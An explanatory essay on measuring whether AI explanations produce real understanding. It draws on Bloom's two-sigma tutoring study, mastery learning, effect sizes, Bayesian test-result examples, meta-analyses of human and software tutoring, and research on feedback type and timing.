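# Judging whether AI explanations help people understand: what research on tutoring, mastery learning and feedback can measure

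## Bloom's claim and the difference between understanding and accepting an explanation

In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, published "The 2 Sigma Problem", an essay comparing three ways of teaching the same material. One group of students had ordinary class lessons. A second group also learned in a class, but through mastery learning, in which the teacher quizzes students after each unit, corrects what they missed and quizzes them again before moving on. The third group had tutors instead of a class, with the same routine of quizzes and corrections. Bloom's main claim was that the average tutored student scored above 98% of the students in the ordinary class, while the average mastery-learning student scored above roughly 84% of them. He also reported that about 90% of the tutored students reached a level that only the top fifth of the ordinary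 class reached.

"Sigma" means one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, and the tutored students averaged two standard deviations above the ordinary class. The data came from two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke, who randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to the three conditions for three weeks. The younger children learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography, topics chosen because they were new to the students. Paul von Hippel, a public-policy professor at the University of Texas at Austin, reexamined both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (2024) and concluded that the two-sigma gap in those experiments was real, though nobody has replicated it and most tutoring achieves far less.

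Bloom thought giving every child a private tutor would be too expensive for most societies, so he asked how a teacher with a whole class could get results as good as a tutor's. He guessed that combining two or three cheaper changes, for example to the materials, the teacher's methods or the support at home, might be enough.

Software developers took this as a challenge. By 2001 Albert Corbett of Carnegie Mellon University was describing computer tutors as a solution to the two-sigma problem. In May 2023 Sal Khan, founder of the online-learning organisation Khan Academy, gave a talk called "The Two Sigma Solution" to promote its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The following year OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that children will have virtual tutors offering "personalized instruction in any subject, in any language", a line quoted in Axios' *An AI tutor for every kid* (2024). *One Click Away*,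 a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, starts from the same promise of a personal tutor for every student. Developers also still measure their tutors against Bloom's number. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, the developers of four AI tutors for pharmacy students compare their pilot results with Bloom's two standard deviations, even though the advantage they found for students who used one of the tutors was not statistically significant.

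People use AI systems for tutoring, but they also ask them to explain a lab result, a tax rule or an error message. To judge whether such an explanation worked, we need something to compare it with. Research on human teaching is a natural place to look, since it includes decades of experiments that measured what learners could do after someone explained something to them. It isn't obvious that these findings can serve as targets for AI explanations, because Bloom's figure describes three weeks of lessons for schoolchildren, while an AI explanation may be a few paragraphs that an adult reads once.

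### One cycle of mastery learning

*The Rest of the Story* (2007), by Thomas Guskey, an education researcher at the University of Kentucky, describes a typical classroom. It was published by ASCD, an American association of educators. A fourth-grade teacher has spent two weeks on multiplying and dividing fractions. He gives a quiz of 20 to 25 minutes, goes over it with the class, and reminds everyone that the standard is 80% correct. Students who reached the standard move to enrichment work, such as writing their own word problems, or volunteer to tutor classmates. The others get correction. The teacher explains the difficult ideas again with different materials, leads the group through practice problems, and then goes from student to student asking questions.

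Guskey insists that the correction must take a different approach from the original lesson. Some teachers just repeat themselves "louder and more slowly", he writes, and this seldom works. He traces the routine to tutoring, where a tutor points out a student's mistake and explains further on the spot. Mastery learning is an attempt to bring some of this to a class of thirty.

After a class period or two of correction, the students take a second quiz. It covers the same goals with somewhat different questions (Guskey, *Lessons of Mastery Learning*, ASCD, 2010), so remembering the answers to the first quiz is not enough. Then the class starts the next unit. Correction typically adds 10–20% to the time a unit takes, at least at first. Bloom argued that later units would go faster because fewer students would arrive without the basics. Anania set the passing mark at 80% and Burke set it at 90%.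 Tutored students who missed the mark on the second quiz got more feedback and another quiz.

The second quiz gives students another chance and also tests the teacher's correction. If the new explanation of fractions worked, students who failed the first quiz can now solve fraction problems they have not seen before, so the teacher does not need to ask them whether it was clear. An exchange with an AI assistant usually ends without such a test. The user asks a question, reads the explanation, perhaps says thanks, and leaves.

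### Effect sizes and percentiles

To compare results across different tests, researchers express them as an effect size, written *d* (or *g*, for a version with a small-sample correction). It is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{X}_T - \bar{X}_C}{s_p}$$

Here $\bar{X}_T$ and $\bar{X}_C$ are the averages of the taught group and the comparison group, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of the two groups. Lipsey, Puzio and colleagues (2012) give an example in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, a guide for the US Department of Education. Two groups differ by 10 points on a reading test whose standard deviation is 40, so *d* = 10/40 = 0.25. If the standard deviation were 20, the same 10 points would make *d* = 0.5.

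An effect size is easier to picture as a percentile, meaning the share of the comparison group that the average member of the taught group outscores. The conversions below follow Lipsey and colleagues and assume that scores form a bell curve. The last column continues their example of a test with a standard deviation of 40.

| Effect size (*d*) | Percentile of the average taught learner within the comparison group | Taught learners who still score below the comparison average | Difference in points |
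|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 58th | 42% | 8 |
| 0.4 | 66th | 34% | 16 |
| 0.8 | 79th | 21% | 32 |
| 2.0 | 98th | 2% | 80 |

At *d* = 0.2 the two groups overlap almost completely. At 2.0 they barely do, which is why Bloom's claim attracted so much attention.

The percentiles in the table are for a group that starts at the middle of the distribution. A gain of 0.5 takes that group from the 50th percentile to the 69th, but it takes a group at the 5th percentile only to the 13th. Statistical significance doesn't show that a difference is large, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial one significant. Lipsey and colleagues point out that people from a narrow population differ less from one another, which shrinks the denominator, so the same gain yields a larger effect size. An AI developer who recruits from a single university course should therefore expect a bigger *d* than one who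 recruits from the general public, even if both groups learn the same amount.

Lipsey and colleagues also advise against the familiar labels "small" for an effect size of 0.2, "medium" for 0.5 and "large" for 0.8. The statistician Jacob Cohen based these labels on a general impression of social and behavioural research, but an effect of 0.25 is large on standardised school tests.

### What a user can do after reading that a positive test may mean low risk

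Suppose a user asks an AI system what a positive mammogram means for a woman in her sixties. The figures come from a question that Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, put to medical students in South Korea. Of women this age, 1% have breast cancer. The chance of a positive mammogram is 90% for a woman who has it and 9% for a woman who does not.

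The AI explains with counts. Of 1,000 such women, 10 have cancer, and 9 of those test positive. The other 990 do not have cancer, but about 89 of them test positive anyway. That makes 98 positive results, of which 9 are real, so a woman with a positive result has roughly a 9% chance of having cancer. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* works through the same numbers with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

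$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.09} \approx 9\%$$

The user says the explanation is clear and believes the answer. Saying it is clear is evidence of *perceived understanding*, or how well people say they understand. Believing the answer, approving of it or acting on it is *acceptance*, and people can accept an explanation that is wrong or that they didn't follow. *Understanding* is what the person can do without help after the explanation, such as solving a new problem, predicting a new case or spotting an error. Neither the user's statement nor their belief shows whether they can do these things.

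A new case can test whether the user understood the explanation. A clinic uses a test with the same error rates on a group in which 20% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 200 are ill and 180 of them test positive, along with 72 of the 800 who are healthy. The chance that a positive result is real is now 180 out of 252, or about 71%. A user who learned to weigh true positives against false ones can work this out. Another user may have learned only that a positive result is probably a false alarm, and would wrongly tell that to all 252 patients who test positive. Both users accepted a correct conclusion about the mammogram, and both could have called the explanation clear.

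The wrong answers also show which mistake a person made, because Kim and colleagues built their multiple-choice options from common mistakes on such problems. In the clinic case, someone who answers 20% has repeated the share of patients who are ill, someone who answers 90% has confused the test's detection rate with the chance of disease, and someone who answers 81% has subtracted the false-positive rate from the detection rate.

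A user can also understand an explanation without accepting it. They might follow every step about the mammogram and still reject the 9%, because a strong family history means that the starting risk in this case is not 1%. That user has understood the explanation better than one who simply agrees. If the AI had instead made the common mistake and given a 90% chance of cancer, a fluent explanation might have seemed just as clear, and an evaluation that counts agreement as success would have given it the top score. Research on "appropriate reliance" addresses this problem by examining whether people follow an AI's advice when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper from this research, uses a mammogram example to show how easily people ignore the rarity of a disease. Its error rates are slightly different, so the right answer is about 7%.

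Studies of AI explanations differ in which of these they measure. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested explanations that a language model wrote to accompany charts of how other AI models reach their predictions. The explanations raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and perceived trust by 0.26 points. The 0.35 is not comparable to the third of a standard deviation that von Hippel, in Education Next, considers typical of intense, well-designed tutoring, because the first is in points on an opinion scale and the second is in standard deviations on a test. *PatchLens* (2026) compares two interactive tools for learning how language models generate text. It matches thirteen multiple-choice questions, covering nine learning objectives, with items on which participants rate their own understanding, so the researchers can check how accurately participants judged what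 they knew.

These measurements need to be kept separate because their results can disagree. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 German medical and psychology students a test-result problem in two wordings. One used counts, as in the mammogram explanation. The other used odds, with the information that a positive result raises the chance of infection eightfold. Students rated the counts much easier to understand, and for a single positive result more of them answered correctly with counts (36% against 22%). For two positive results in a row, more answered correctly with odds (11% against 5%). High ratings from a language model acting as judge are also not enough to show that an explanation helps people learn. In exploratory comparisons in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), the better-rated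 AI explanations gave learners no advantage over working things out alone.

The definition of understanding leaves open how long after the explanation the person should still be able to do the new problem, and the answer can change which explanation looks better. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* describes an experiment by Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer on problems of the mammogram type. People who learned to put the numbers into the formula went from almost no correct answers to about 60%, and people who learned to draw the problem as counts reached 75–90%. Both groups could handle new problems. Five weeks later the formula group had dropped to around 20%, while the other group's scores stayed high. (A reward for correct answers kept formula learners at about 70%, apparently because some of them went home and practised.)

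Kim and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they compared 15-minute videos of the two methods. Students scored 87% with counts and 86% with the formula straight afterwards, then 72% and 68% a month later. Both differences were well within chance. But most of these students had already studied the topic. Among those who had not, the scores after a month were 75% with counts and 59% with the formula. In this group, the students taught with counts also did better on problems about defective materials and tax returns, which need the same reasoning outside medicine. This was an after-the-fact comparison of a subgroup, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The students took the follow-up remotely, so no lab assistant could see what help they used.

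## What tutoring achieves and which number to compare an AI with

Anania's and Burke's students took their final test right after the three weeks of lessons, and it covered only what they had been taught. Both conditions favour a large effect. An unfamiliar topic does too, because it is easier to show a big improvement when everyone starts from zero. Before comparing an AI with Bloom's number, we also need to know what else the tutored children got besides a tutor.

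### What went into the two standard deviations

Most tutoring adds to a child's normal lessons, but here it replaced them. According to von Hippel's account in Education Next, the tutors were also trained to summarise often, go step by step, give enough examples, ask leading questions and praise progress. Burke thought the most important part of the training was perhaps learning to manage feedback and correction. The teachers of the other two groups had no such training, so nobody can tell how much it contributed to the tutored students' results. The extra quizzes and corrections also gave the tutored students about an hour more teaching a week than the ordinary class.

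The corrections seem to have mattered a great deal, although Bloom had written that tutored students needed very little corrective work. In the first week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 11 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. The difference was 20 points in the second week and 30 in the third.

The mastery-learning group followed the same routine without tutors, so its results give a rough idea of how much the tutors added. Olney, D'Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors*, use the averages from the two dissertations. Tutoring with mastery learning came out 1.91 standard deviations above the ordinary class, and mastery learning alone came out 1.06 above it:

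$$1.91 - 1.06 = 0.85$$

Von Hippel's figures, 1.1 for mastery learning and 0.9 for tutoring, look like the same numbers after rounding. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, give 1.2 and 0.8 without showing how they averaged the experiments. Bloom used round numbers, 2.00 for tutoring and 1.00 for mastery learning. By any of these figures, half or more of the effect came from mastery learning, which a teacher can use with a whole class.

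The subtraction is valid only if the effects of tutoring and mastery learning are additive, and they may not be. Corrections might work better from a tutor than from a teacher with thirty students. Neither dissertation had a group with tutors but no mastery learning.

Kurt VanLehn, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, raised two more problems in a 2011 review quoted on the blog Isegoria. In five of the six experiments in the dissertations, each tutor taught three children at a time. The only one-to-one experiment, one of Anania's, had an effect of 1.95, close to the rest, so Bloom's number is poor evidence for one-to-one tutoring in particular.

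VanLehn also thought the comparison with mastery learning was unfair. By his reading of Anania's dissertation, tutored students had to score 90% to move on, while the mastery-learning class needed only 80%. He suggested that this alone could explain the tutors' advantage. Von Hippel, however, reports that Anania's tutored students also needed only 80%. The disagreement seems to matter little. Olney and colleagues accept VanLehn's version, but they cite a meta-analysis (a study that statistically combines the results of earlier ones) in which raising the required score from 80% to 90% made almost no difference to learning.

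Even so, the result of these randomised experiments need not be a mistake, because its two parts are about as large as other research would predict. Von Hippel cites meta-analyses that put the effect of testing with feedback at 0.73 to 0.96 standard deviations on narrow tests like those Anania and Burke used, and the effect of tutoring at 0.84. Anania and Burke combined the two and got roughly the sum of these effects. José Luis Ricón, whose review Isegoria excerpts, calls two sigma mostly an outlier but thinks Bloom "was on to something", because both tutoring and mastery learning have experimental support.

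Bloom's defenders can also point to the Digital Tutor, a program from the US defence research agency DARPA that trains Navy computer technicians. Kulik and Fletcher describe two evaluations in which its students beat a classroom group by 1.97 and 3.18 standard deviations, although their courses were less than half as long. The tests included a four-hour written exam and an oral exam before a board. But the evaluations had only 40 and 24 students, and were the only outliers among the 50 that Kulik and Fletcher reviewed.

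Bloom wrongly presented the result as typical of tutoring. His essay lists tutoring at 2.00 in a table he said he had adapted from Herb Walberg of the University of Illinois at Chicago. Walberg's own figure for tutoring was 0.40, as the two tables show when printed side by side in Education Next. Bloom kept that figure in his table but relabelled it as the effect of "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring".

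### Human tutors in larger sets of studies

Two years before Bloom's essay, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik combined 65 studies of tutoring in schools. Only one, a dissertation with 32 students, found a two-sigma effect. Von Hippel gives their average as 0.33 standard deviations, while Kulik and Fletcher give it as 0.40. An average student would rise to the 63rd percentile with the first figure and the 66th with the second, so it hardly matters which one an evaluator uses. In 2020 Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan found an average of 0.37 across 96 studies, none of which reached two standard deviations. Their review covered only randomised studies, so its average is the better one to quote.

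An effect of 0.37 is large for education research. Matthew Kraft of Brown University found that most educational interventions have effects of 0.1 or less, and suggested that Bloom's claim had helped give researchers unrealistic expectations.

It seems to matter surprisingly little who the tutor is. Cohen and his co-authors mostly reviewed peer tutoring, in which pupils teach other pupils. Olney and colleagues compared several meta-analyses and found a median effect of 0.40 for child tutors and 0.38 for adult tutors. In one of those meta-analyses, trained tutors did only slightly better than untrained ones (0.41 against 0.36). The studies being compared differed in many other ways, so these results don't show that a tutor's skill makes no difference. But they do make it hard to argue that Bloom's tutors succeeded because they were exceptional, especially since those tutors were undergraduates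 with a week of training.

The amount and organisation of the tutoring probably matter more. Von Hippel describes an evaluation of private tutoring that four large school districts bought for disadvantaged students between 2008 and 2012. Students got half an hour a week on average, usually shared with several others, and only Chicago saw any benefit, of 0.06. Some of Chicago's high schools then hired another provider, Saga Education, whose tutors taught two students at a time for 45 minutes a day, starting with warm-up problems and ending with a short quiz. Maths scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37. An evaluator could use either programme to claim that an AI "matches human tutoring", and the first would be very easy to match.

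### Narrow and broad tests

The average from Cohen et al. combines results from two kinds of test. Tutoring raised scores by 0.84 standard deviations on tests that researchers had written to match the teaching, and by 0.27, about a third as much, on standardised tests.

Kulik and Fletcher found an even wider gap for *intelligent tutoring systems*, programs that give hints and feedback while a student works through a problem. The 50 evaluations they reviewed all predate language models. The median effect was 0.66, but the average was 0.73 on tests that teachers or researchers developed locally, 0.45 in evaluations that used both local and standardised tests, and 0.13 on standardised tests. Kraft found the same pattern for educational interventions in general, with effects about twice as large on narrow tests as on broad ones.

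A made-up example shows how the same learning can produce such different numbers. Suppose tutoring helps students answer two more questions correctly on a topic. A narrow test has ten questions, all on that topic, and a standard deviation of 2.5 questions, so the effect is 2/2.5 = 0.8. A broad test has the same ten questions plus forty on other topics, and its standard deviation is 8 questions because students also differ in how well they know those topics. The gain is still two questions, so the effect is 2/8 = 0.25.

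Broad tests may also measure a different skill from the one a program teaches. In one study that Kulik and Fletcher describe, an algebra program that emphasised problem solving had an effect of 0.99 on tests of problem solving but 0.36 on standardised multiple-choice tests. Both numbers come from the same study, so a difference between programs or schools cannot explain the gap.

When Kulik and Fletcher compared only evaluations that used the same type of test, the size of the effect was not clearly related to any other feature of the studies, including the subject, the students' level and the length of the programme. But only nine evaluations used standardised tests alone, so the comparison could easily have missed a relationship in that group. The largest evaluation followed 9,840 students for a year, 4,296 of whom used an algebra program, and found an effect of 0.20 on a standardised test.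 The other recent reviews that Kulik and Fletcher list report average effects of tutoring software ranging from about zero, for an algebra program in high schools, to 0.58. Differences in the tests probably explain part of this range.

A narrow test can still be a fair one. Kulik and Fletcher excluded evaluations whose tests reused questions from the teaching materials, so memorised answers can't account for the 0.73. A narrow test is usually the right choice for an AI that explains one topic, since nobody expects a few paragraphs about mammograms to raise a person's general mathematics score. But it is a mistake to compare the result with one from a broad test. If users gain 0.4 on questions about the topic the AI has just explained, the AI has done about half as well as tutoring usually does on narrow tests. It hasn't matched a human tutor who raised scores on a state examination by 0.37.

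### Why finer interaction stopped helping

Human tutors can respond to anything a student says, so researchers long expected them to beat software easily. VanLehn's 2011 review tested this by sorting tutoring by how often the tutor can step in. *Answer-based* software responds only to a final answer. *Step-based* software responds to each step of a written solution. In the physics homework program Andes, for example, a student draws the axes, draws an arrow for a force and types an equation, and the program checks each one immediately. *Substep-based* software discusses the reasoning behind a step, usually in typed dialogue.

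The averages below come from VanLehn (2012), in *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*. The comparison group learned the same content without tutoring, according to the review's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *How good are computers as tutors?* (2013).

| Type of tutoring | Average effect compared with no tutoring | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 0.31 | 165 |
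| Step-based software | 0.76 | 28 |
| Substep-based software | 0.40 | 26 |
| Human tutor | 0.79 | 10 |

VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, explains the jump from answers to steps by the number of inferences a student has to make between responses from the tutor. Suppose a problem takes twelve inferences. Answer-based software responds only after the twelfth, so a wrong answer could come from a mistake in any of them. If the software checks a step after every three inferences, the student has only three to search, and a hint only has to get the student to the next step.

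The benefit of more detailed interaction levels off at step-based tutoring, so discussing every inference with the student adds little. Researchers call this pattern the interaction plateau. One explanation, from LearnLab's *Interaction plateau*, is that good exercises are designed with steps close enough together that most students can eventually work out how to get to the next one, given feedback and hints. A tutor who talks a student through the gap is then supplying reasoning the student could have done alone.

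The best evidence comes from experiments that kept the content the same and changed only the interaction. VanLehn and colleagues asked students to write short essays on physics questions, such as whether the earth exerts a force on the sun. When an essay left out or misstated a step in the argument, some students discussed it with a human tutor by typed messages, others discussed it with one of two dialogue programs, and a fourth group read a text explaining the correct step. All four groups scored about the same afterwards, roughly 1.0 standard deviation above students who had only read a textbook. The same pattern appeared in every later experiment in the series except one, in which students who had never taken college physics used materials written for students who had. In that experiment, human tutoring worked better than the text, presumably because the tutors could explain the material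 in simpler terms.

VanLehn also cites three experiments in which Andes taught a concept through either a dialogue or a text with the same content. Dialogue did no better in any of them, but they had only 26, 21 and 12 students, too few to detect a modest advantage. In the ten comparisons of human tutors with step-based software, the humans were ahead by 0.21 on average, and three of the ten differences were statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that human tutors are slightly better than that they are no better.

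The low average for substep-based software, 0.40, probably has more to do with which studies VanLehn combined, and what their comparison groups did, than with the more detailed dialogue. In direct comparisons, substep-based software was 0.16 ahead of step-based software, though none of the eleven differences was significant, and Kulik and Fletcher found nearly identical averages for the two types (0.63 and 0.60). The average for human tutoring also depends on which studies are included. According to Kulik and Fletcher, it falls to 0.68 without Anania's one-to-one experiment.

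Another part of the explanation is that human tutors make little use of their freedom. VanLehn's *What Do Human Tutors Do?* reviews studies that recorded and analysed tutoring sessions. Tutors seldom asked questions that would reveal a student's particular misconception, and when researchers told them what the misconceptions were, they usually taught the same way as before. Telling tutors which correct ideas a student lacked did help. Tutors who worked with the same student for a long time were no more effective than tutors who rotated. Students also asked few questions. Medical students in typed tutoring sessions asked only about 3.3 substantial questions an hour, even though the course was important.

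The conversation itself should therefore earn a conversational AI no credit until it beats a good written explanation of the same thing. However, LearnLab restricts the plateau to complex problems with several steps, and to cases in which everyone learns the same content from the same tasks, so it may not apply to a tax question with a one-step answer. The plateau also doesn't mean that reading is as good as being tutored. In the physics experiments, the students who learned from texts first tried to answer the question themselves, then read an explanation of what they had got wrong. A user who asks an AI a question and reads the reply is more like the students with the textbook.

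### The comparison group and the delay

Kulik and Fletcher left some experiments out of their main analysis because the comparison students had been taught in an unusual way. They read text drawn from the tutoring program or watched recordings of other students using it, so they got much the same explanations as the tutored students but without the interaction. Across six reports, the tutored students were ahead by an average of 0.18 (median 0.24), compared with about 0.60 in evaluations against ordinary teaching. The results in the six reports ranged from 0.50 in favour of tutoring to 0.36 against it.

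In Saiying Steenbergen-Hu and Harris Cooper's review of 35 college evaluations, which Kulik and Fletcher summarise, tutoring software was 0.86 ahead of no instruction, 0.37 ahead of ordinary instruction and 0.25 behind human tutors. A developer could therefore make the same program look impressive, moderately useful or inferior by changing only the comparison group.

The delay before the test can matter just as much. Olney and colleagues tested Guru, a biology program modelled on expert human tutors, with 34 tenth graders over nine weeks. Each student had sessions of about 35 minutes with the program in some weeks and with a human tutor in others. The human tutors knew biology well but were not experienced tutors. Results were compared with those on other biology topics that the students learned only in class. Right after the sessions, the program had an effect of 0.71 and the human tutors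 0.66. One to two weeks later, these had dropped to 0.36 and 0.39. Some of the advantage may have come from extra time, since tutored topics got a session on top of the class lesson. The trial was small and students missed more sessions as it went on, but the results suggest that comparing a delayed test with an average from immediate ones can mislead.

### Reference numbers for an evaluation

The table below gives a reasonable comparison for common types of evaluation. For an AI explanation that someone reads or discusses once, the first row is usually the fairest, because without the AI the person would probably have read an article on the subject. If the comparison group learned nothing about the topic, the AI should be ahead by much more, and a result of 0.7 would be slightly worse than older tutoring software achieved. Duration matters mainly because longer trials tend to use broader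 tests. Bloom's figure applies only to the last row, where the evaluation repeats most of what Anania and Burke did. If the comparison group in such a study also gets quizzes, corrections and retests, the figure to use is 0.85.

| Test | Comparison group | Duration | Reference effect size | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, taken immediately | Reads or watches the same explanations without interaction | One or a few sessions | 0.2 | Kulik and Fletcher |
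| Narrow, taken immediately | Ordinary teaching of the same content | One session to several months | 0.7–0.8 | Kulik and Fletcher; VanLehn |
| Narrow, taken one to two weeks later | Class lessons only | Several weekly sessions | 0.4, from one small trial | Olney and colleagues |
| Any, where the AI checks only final answers | Same content without tutoring | Any | 0.3 | VanLehn |
| Any | No teaching on the topic | Any | 0.9 | Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper, in Kulik and Fletcher |
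| Any | Human tutor | Any | −0.2 (the AI slightly behind) | VanLehn; Kulik and Fletcher |
| Broad, judged against earlier software | Ordinary lessons | A term or a year | 0.1–0.2 | Kulik and Fletcher |
| Broad, judged against good human tutoring | Ordinary lessons | A term or a year | 0.3 | Education Next |
| Narrow, on a new topic, after tutoring with quizzes, corrections and retests | Ordinary class without corrections or retests | Three weeks | 1.9 | Olney and colleagues |

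## Which features of feedback and explanation help learners

In VanLehn's physics experiments, students learned about as much from a well-chosen text as from a conversation with a tutor, so the content of an explanation must matter a lot. Before recruiting anyone to take a test, an evaluator can easily check content by reading an AI's replies and noting whether they explain a mistake or just point it out.

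Most of the relevant research is about feedback, meaning the information learners get about how their work compares with the goal. An AI's reply to a question the user hasn't tried to answer isn't feedback in this sense, so the findings apply best when the AI is responding to something the user has attempted.

### Why feedback can make performance worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) covers 607 comparisons between people who got feedback on a task and people who did not. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons.

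This surprised many psychologists, who had long assumed that feedback almost always helps. Kluger and DeNisi, in *Feedback Interventions* (1998), trace the assumption partly to an influential 1956 review by the psychologist Ammons. The review cited a mechanical device that immediately showed students whether their multiple-choice answers were correct. Its inventor, Sidney Pressey, had found that it usually improved learning but made it worse in some cases, such as Russian vocabulary. Ammons reported only the improvement. He also took people's liking for feedback as evidence that it improves their performance, which is the same mistake as treating thumbs-up ratings of an AI's corrections as evidence of learning.

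Kluger and DeNisi attribute the harmful cases to where feedback directs people's attention. People compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but they can attend to only a few gaps at a time, and feedback changes which ones they notice. Reading "minus two times minus three is plus six" makes a student think about signs, while reading "you are behind the rest of the class" makes them think about themselves, which takes attention away from the algebra and stirs up feelings that can interfere with it. In the 1996 analysis, feedback worked less well the more it drew attention to the self. Praise and destructive criticism both reduced its benefit, but whether the feedback reported success or failure made no difference on average.

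Feedback that makes learners think about themselves takes mental resources away from a complex task, but it may improve performance on a simple one, much as having an audience does. Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback helped more when the task was simple or familiar, so the people who probably need it most tend to benefit least. They recommend combining feedback with a clear goal, because a goal directs attention back to the task.

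I would not rely heavily on this theory when judging explanations. Kluger and DeNisi say it covers motivation but not learning, and many of their comparisons came from outside education. But the theory does give a reason to be suspicious of an AI that starts every correction with a compliment.

### How much feedback should explain

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 435 education studies drawn from earlier meta-analyses. The average effect was 0.55, or 0.48 without 35 extreme values, and 17% of the effects were negative. Some of the extreme values were implausible, such as the improvements of more than ten standard deviations that an earlier reviewer had credited to music used as a reward.

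John Hattie, one of the three, had previously put the effect of feedback at 0.79, which people still quote. Even 0.48 is a little high as a comparison for a controlled trial, because studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared the same students before and after averaged 0.63. Dissertations averaged 0.36 and journal articles 0.49, probably because disappointing results are harder to publish.

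The amount of information made a large difference:

| Type of feedback | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 | 39 |
| Corrective: typically whether the answer is right, and what the right answer is | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 | 238 |
| High-information | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 | 42 |

The 0.99 figure is a doubtful target for AI explanations because the coding rule behind it asked for more than an explanation of the mistake. Wisniewski and colleagues say that such feedback helps students see what they got wrong, why, and how to avoid it next time. But their rule also required the feedback to help students regulate their own learning, for example by monitoring their attention or motivation, though elsewhere in the paper they say it only sometimes did this. A clear explanation of a sign error might not qualify.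 The researchers also classified the studies from the abstracts alone, and they assigned a feedback type to only about a third of the effects. Half of the effects in the full dataset date from 1985 or earlier.

*Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes* (Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen, 2015) is a better match for AI explanations because it is a meta-analysis of feedback from computers. It combines 70 effects from 40 studies. Telling students only whether they were right had an average effect of 0.05, which is close to zero. Giving the correct answer had an average effect of 0.32. *Elaborated feedback*, which adds information such as an explanation of why an answer is right or wrong, had an average effect of 0.49. Its advantage was larger for higher-order learning (tasks that require more than recall). Feedback also had larger effects in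 mathematics than in languages, science or social science. But individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29.

The choice of test questions can determine whether explanations appear to help students more than correct answers alone. *Supporting learning from text* (Swart, Nielen and Sikkema-de Jong, 2019) describes an experiment by Butler, Godbole and Marsh in which students got either an explanation or just the correct answer. The two groups did equally well on questions about definitions, but the students who had read explanations did better on questions that required an inference from the text.

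Explanations probably help learners more than a bare verdict does, but I'm less sure that a bare verdict is useless. Brummer, de Boer and colleagues (2024), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors*, found an average effect of 0.41 across 116 uses of digital feedback, and concluded that any simple feedback, such as telling learners whether they were right, is better than none. This is hard to reconcile with the effect of 0.05 in the other meta-analysis. The two meta-analyses combine different studies, and Brummer and colleagues found that the effect varied with the subject, the type of assessment and how much control learners had. A verdict may also be enough for learners who can find a mistake on their own once they know they made one.

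### When the feedback comes and when the test comes

"Immediate" and "delayed" can describe either the time between a learner's answer and the feedback or the time between the feedback and the test. A tutor might respond within a second and researchers might test what the student learned a month later, so an evaluation should report both intervals.

Van der Kleij, Feskens and Eggen found smaller effects when feedback was delayed. Many researchers expect the best timing to depend on the task, with immediate feedback better for simple learning and delayed feedback better for complex learning. The averages fit this pattern, but the interaction between timing and type of learning was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of feedback in a computer-based assessment for learning* (2012), van der Kleij, Eggen and colleagues randomly assigned students in Dutch higher education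 to receive immediate explanations, delayed explanations, or delayed feedback saying only whether their answers were right or wrong. The type of feedback had no significant effect.

In a 2014 experiment by Hillary Mullet, Andrew Butler and colleagues, students in an advanced engineering course got feedback on their weekly homework either right after the deadline or a week later. They did better on new exam problems about the same concepts when the feedback came a week later, although they believed that immediate feedback helped them more. The delay probably helped because it made students return to material they had started to forget. Even the immediate feedback came after the homework deadline, much later than a chatbot would give it, so the experiment is better evidence for returning to a topic a week later than for making a user wait for an answer.

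Swart and colleagues studied a finer difference in timing. In the experiments they combined, people read a text and answered questions about it, and feedback raised what they learned by 0.35 on average. Some people answered questions and got feedback while they were still reading, and others did so as soon as they had finished. Both groups got immediate feedback in the usual sense, but the effect was 0.23 during reading and 0.46 after it. Timing also seemed to change which type of feedback worked:

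| Type of feedback | During reading | Directly after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 0.39 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Correct answer | 0.14 (not significant) | 0.61 |
| Elaborated | 0.25 | 0.92 |

The differences within the "during reading" column could be due to chance. After reading, elaborated feedback (0.92) and the correct answer (0.61) both worked better than only telling learners whether they were right. The difference between those two was not significant, and the 0.92 comes from only six comparisons.

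Swart and colleagues suggest that readers need their working memory to build a picture of the whole text, and that a long explanation in the middle interrupts this. This is plausible, but in the only experiment they found that tested both timings directly, students who got feedback during reading did better than students who got it afterwards, though there were only ten in each group. Age may also explain part of the difference. Feedback helped university students (0.50) but had no significant effect on secondary school students (0.09), and more of the studies with secondary students gave it during reading.

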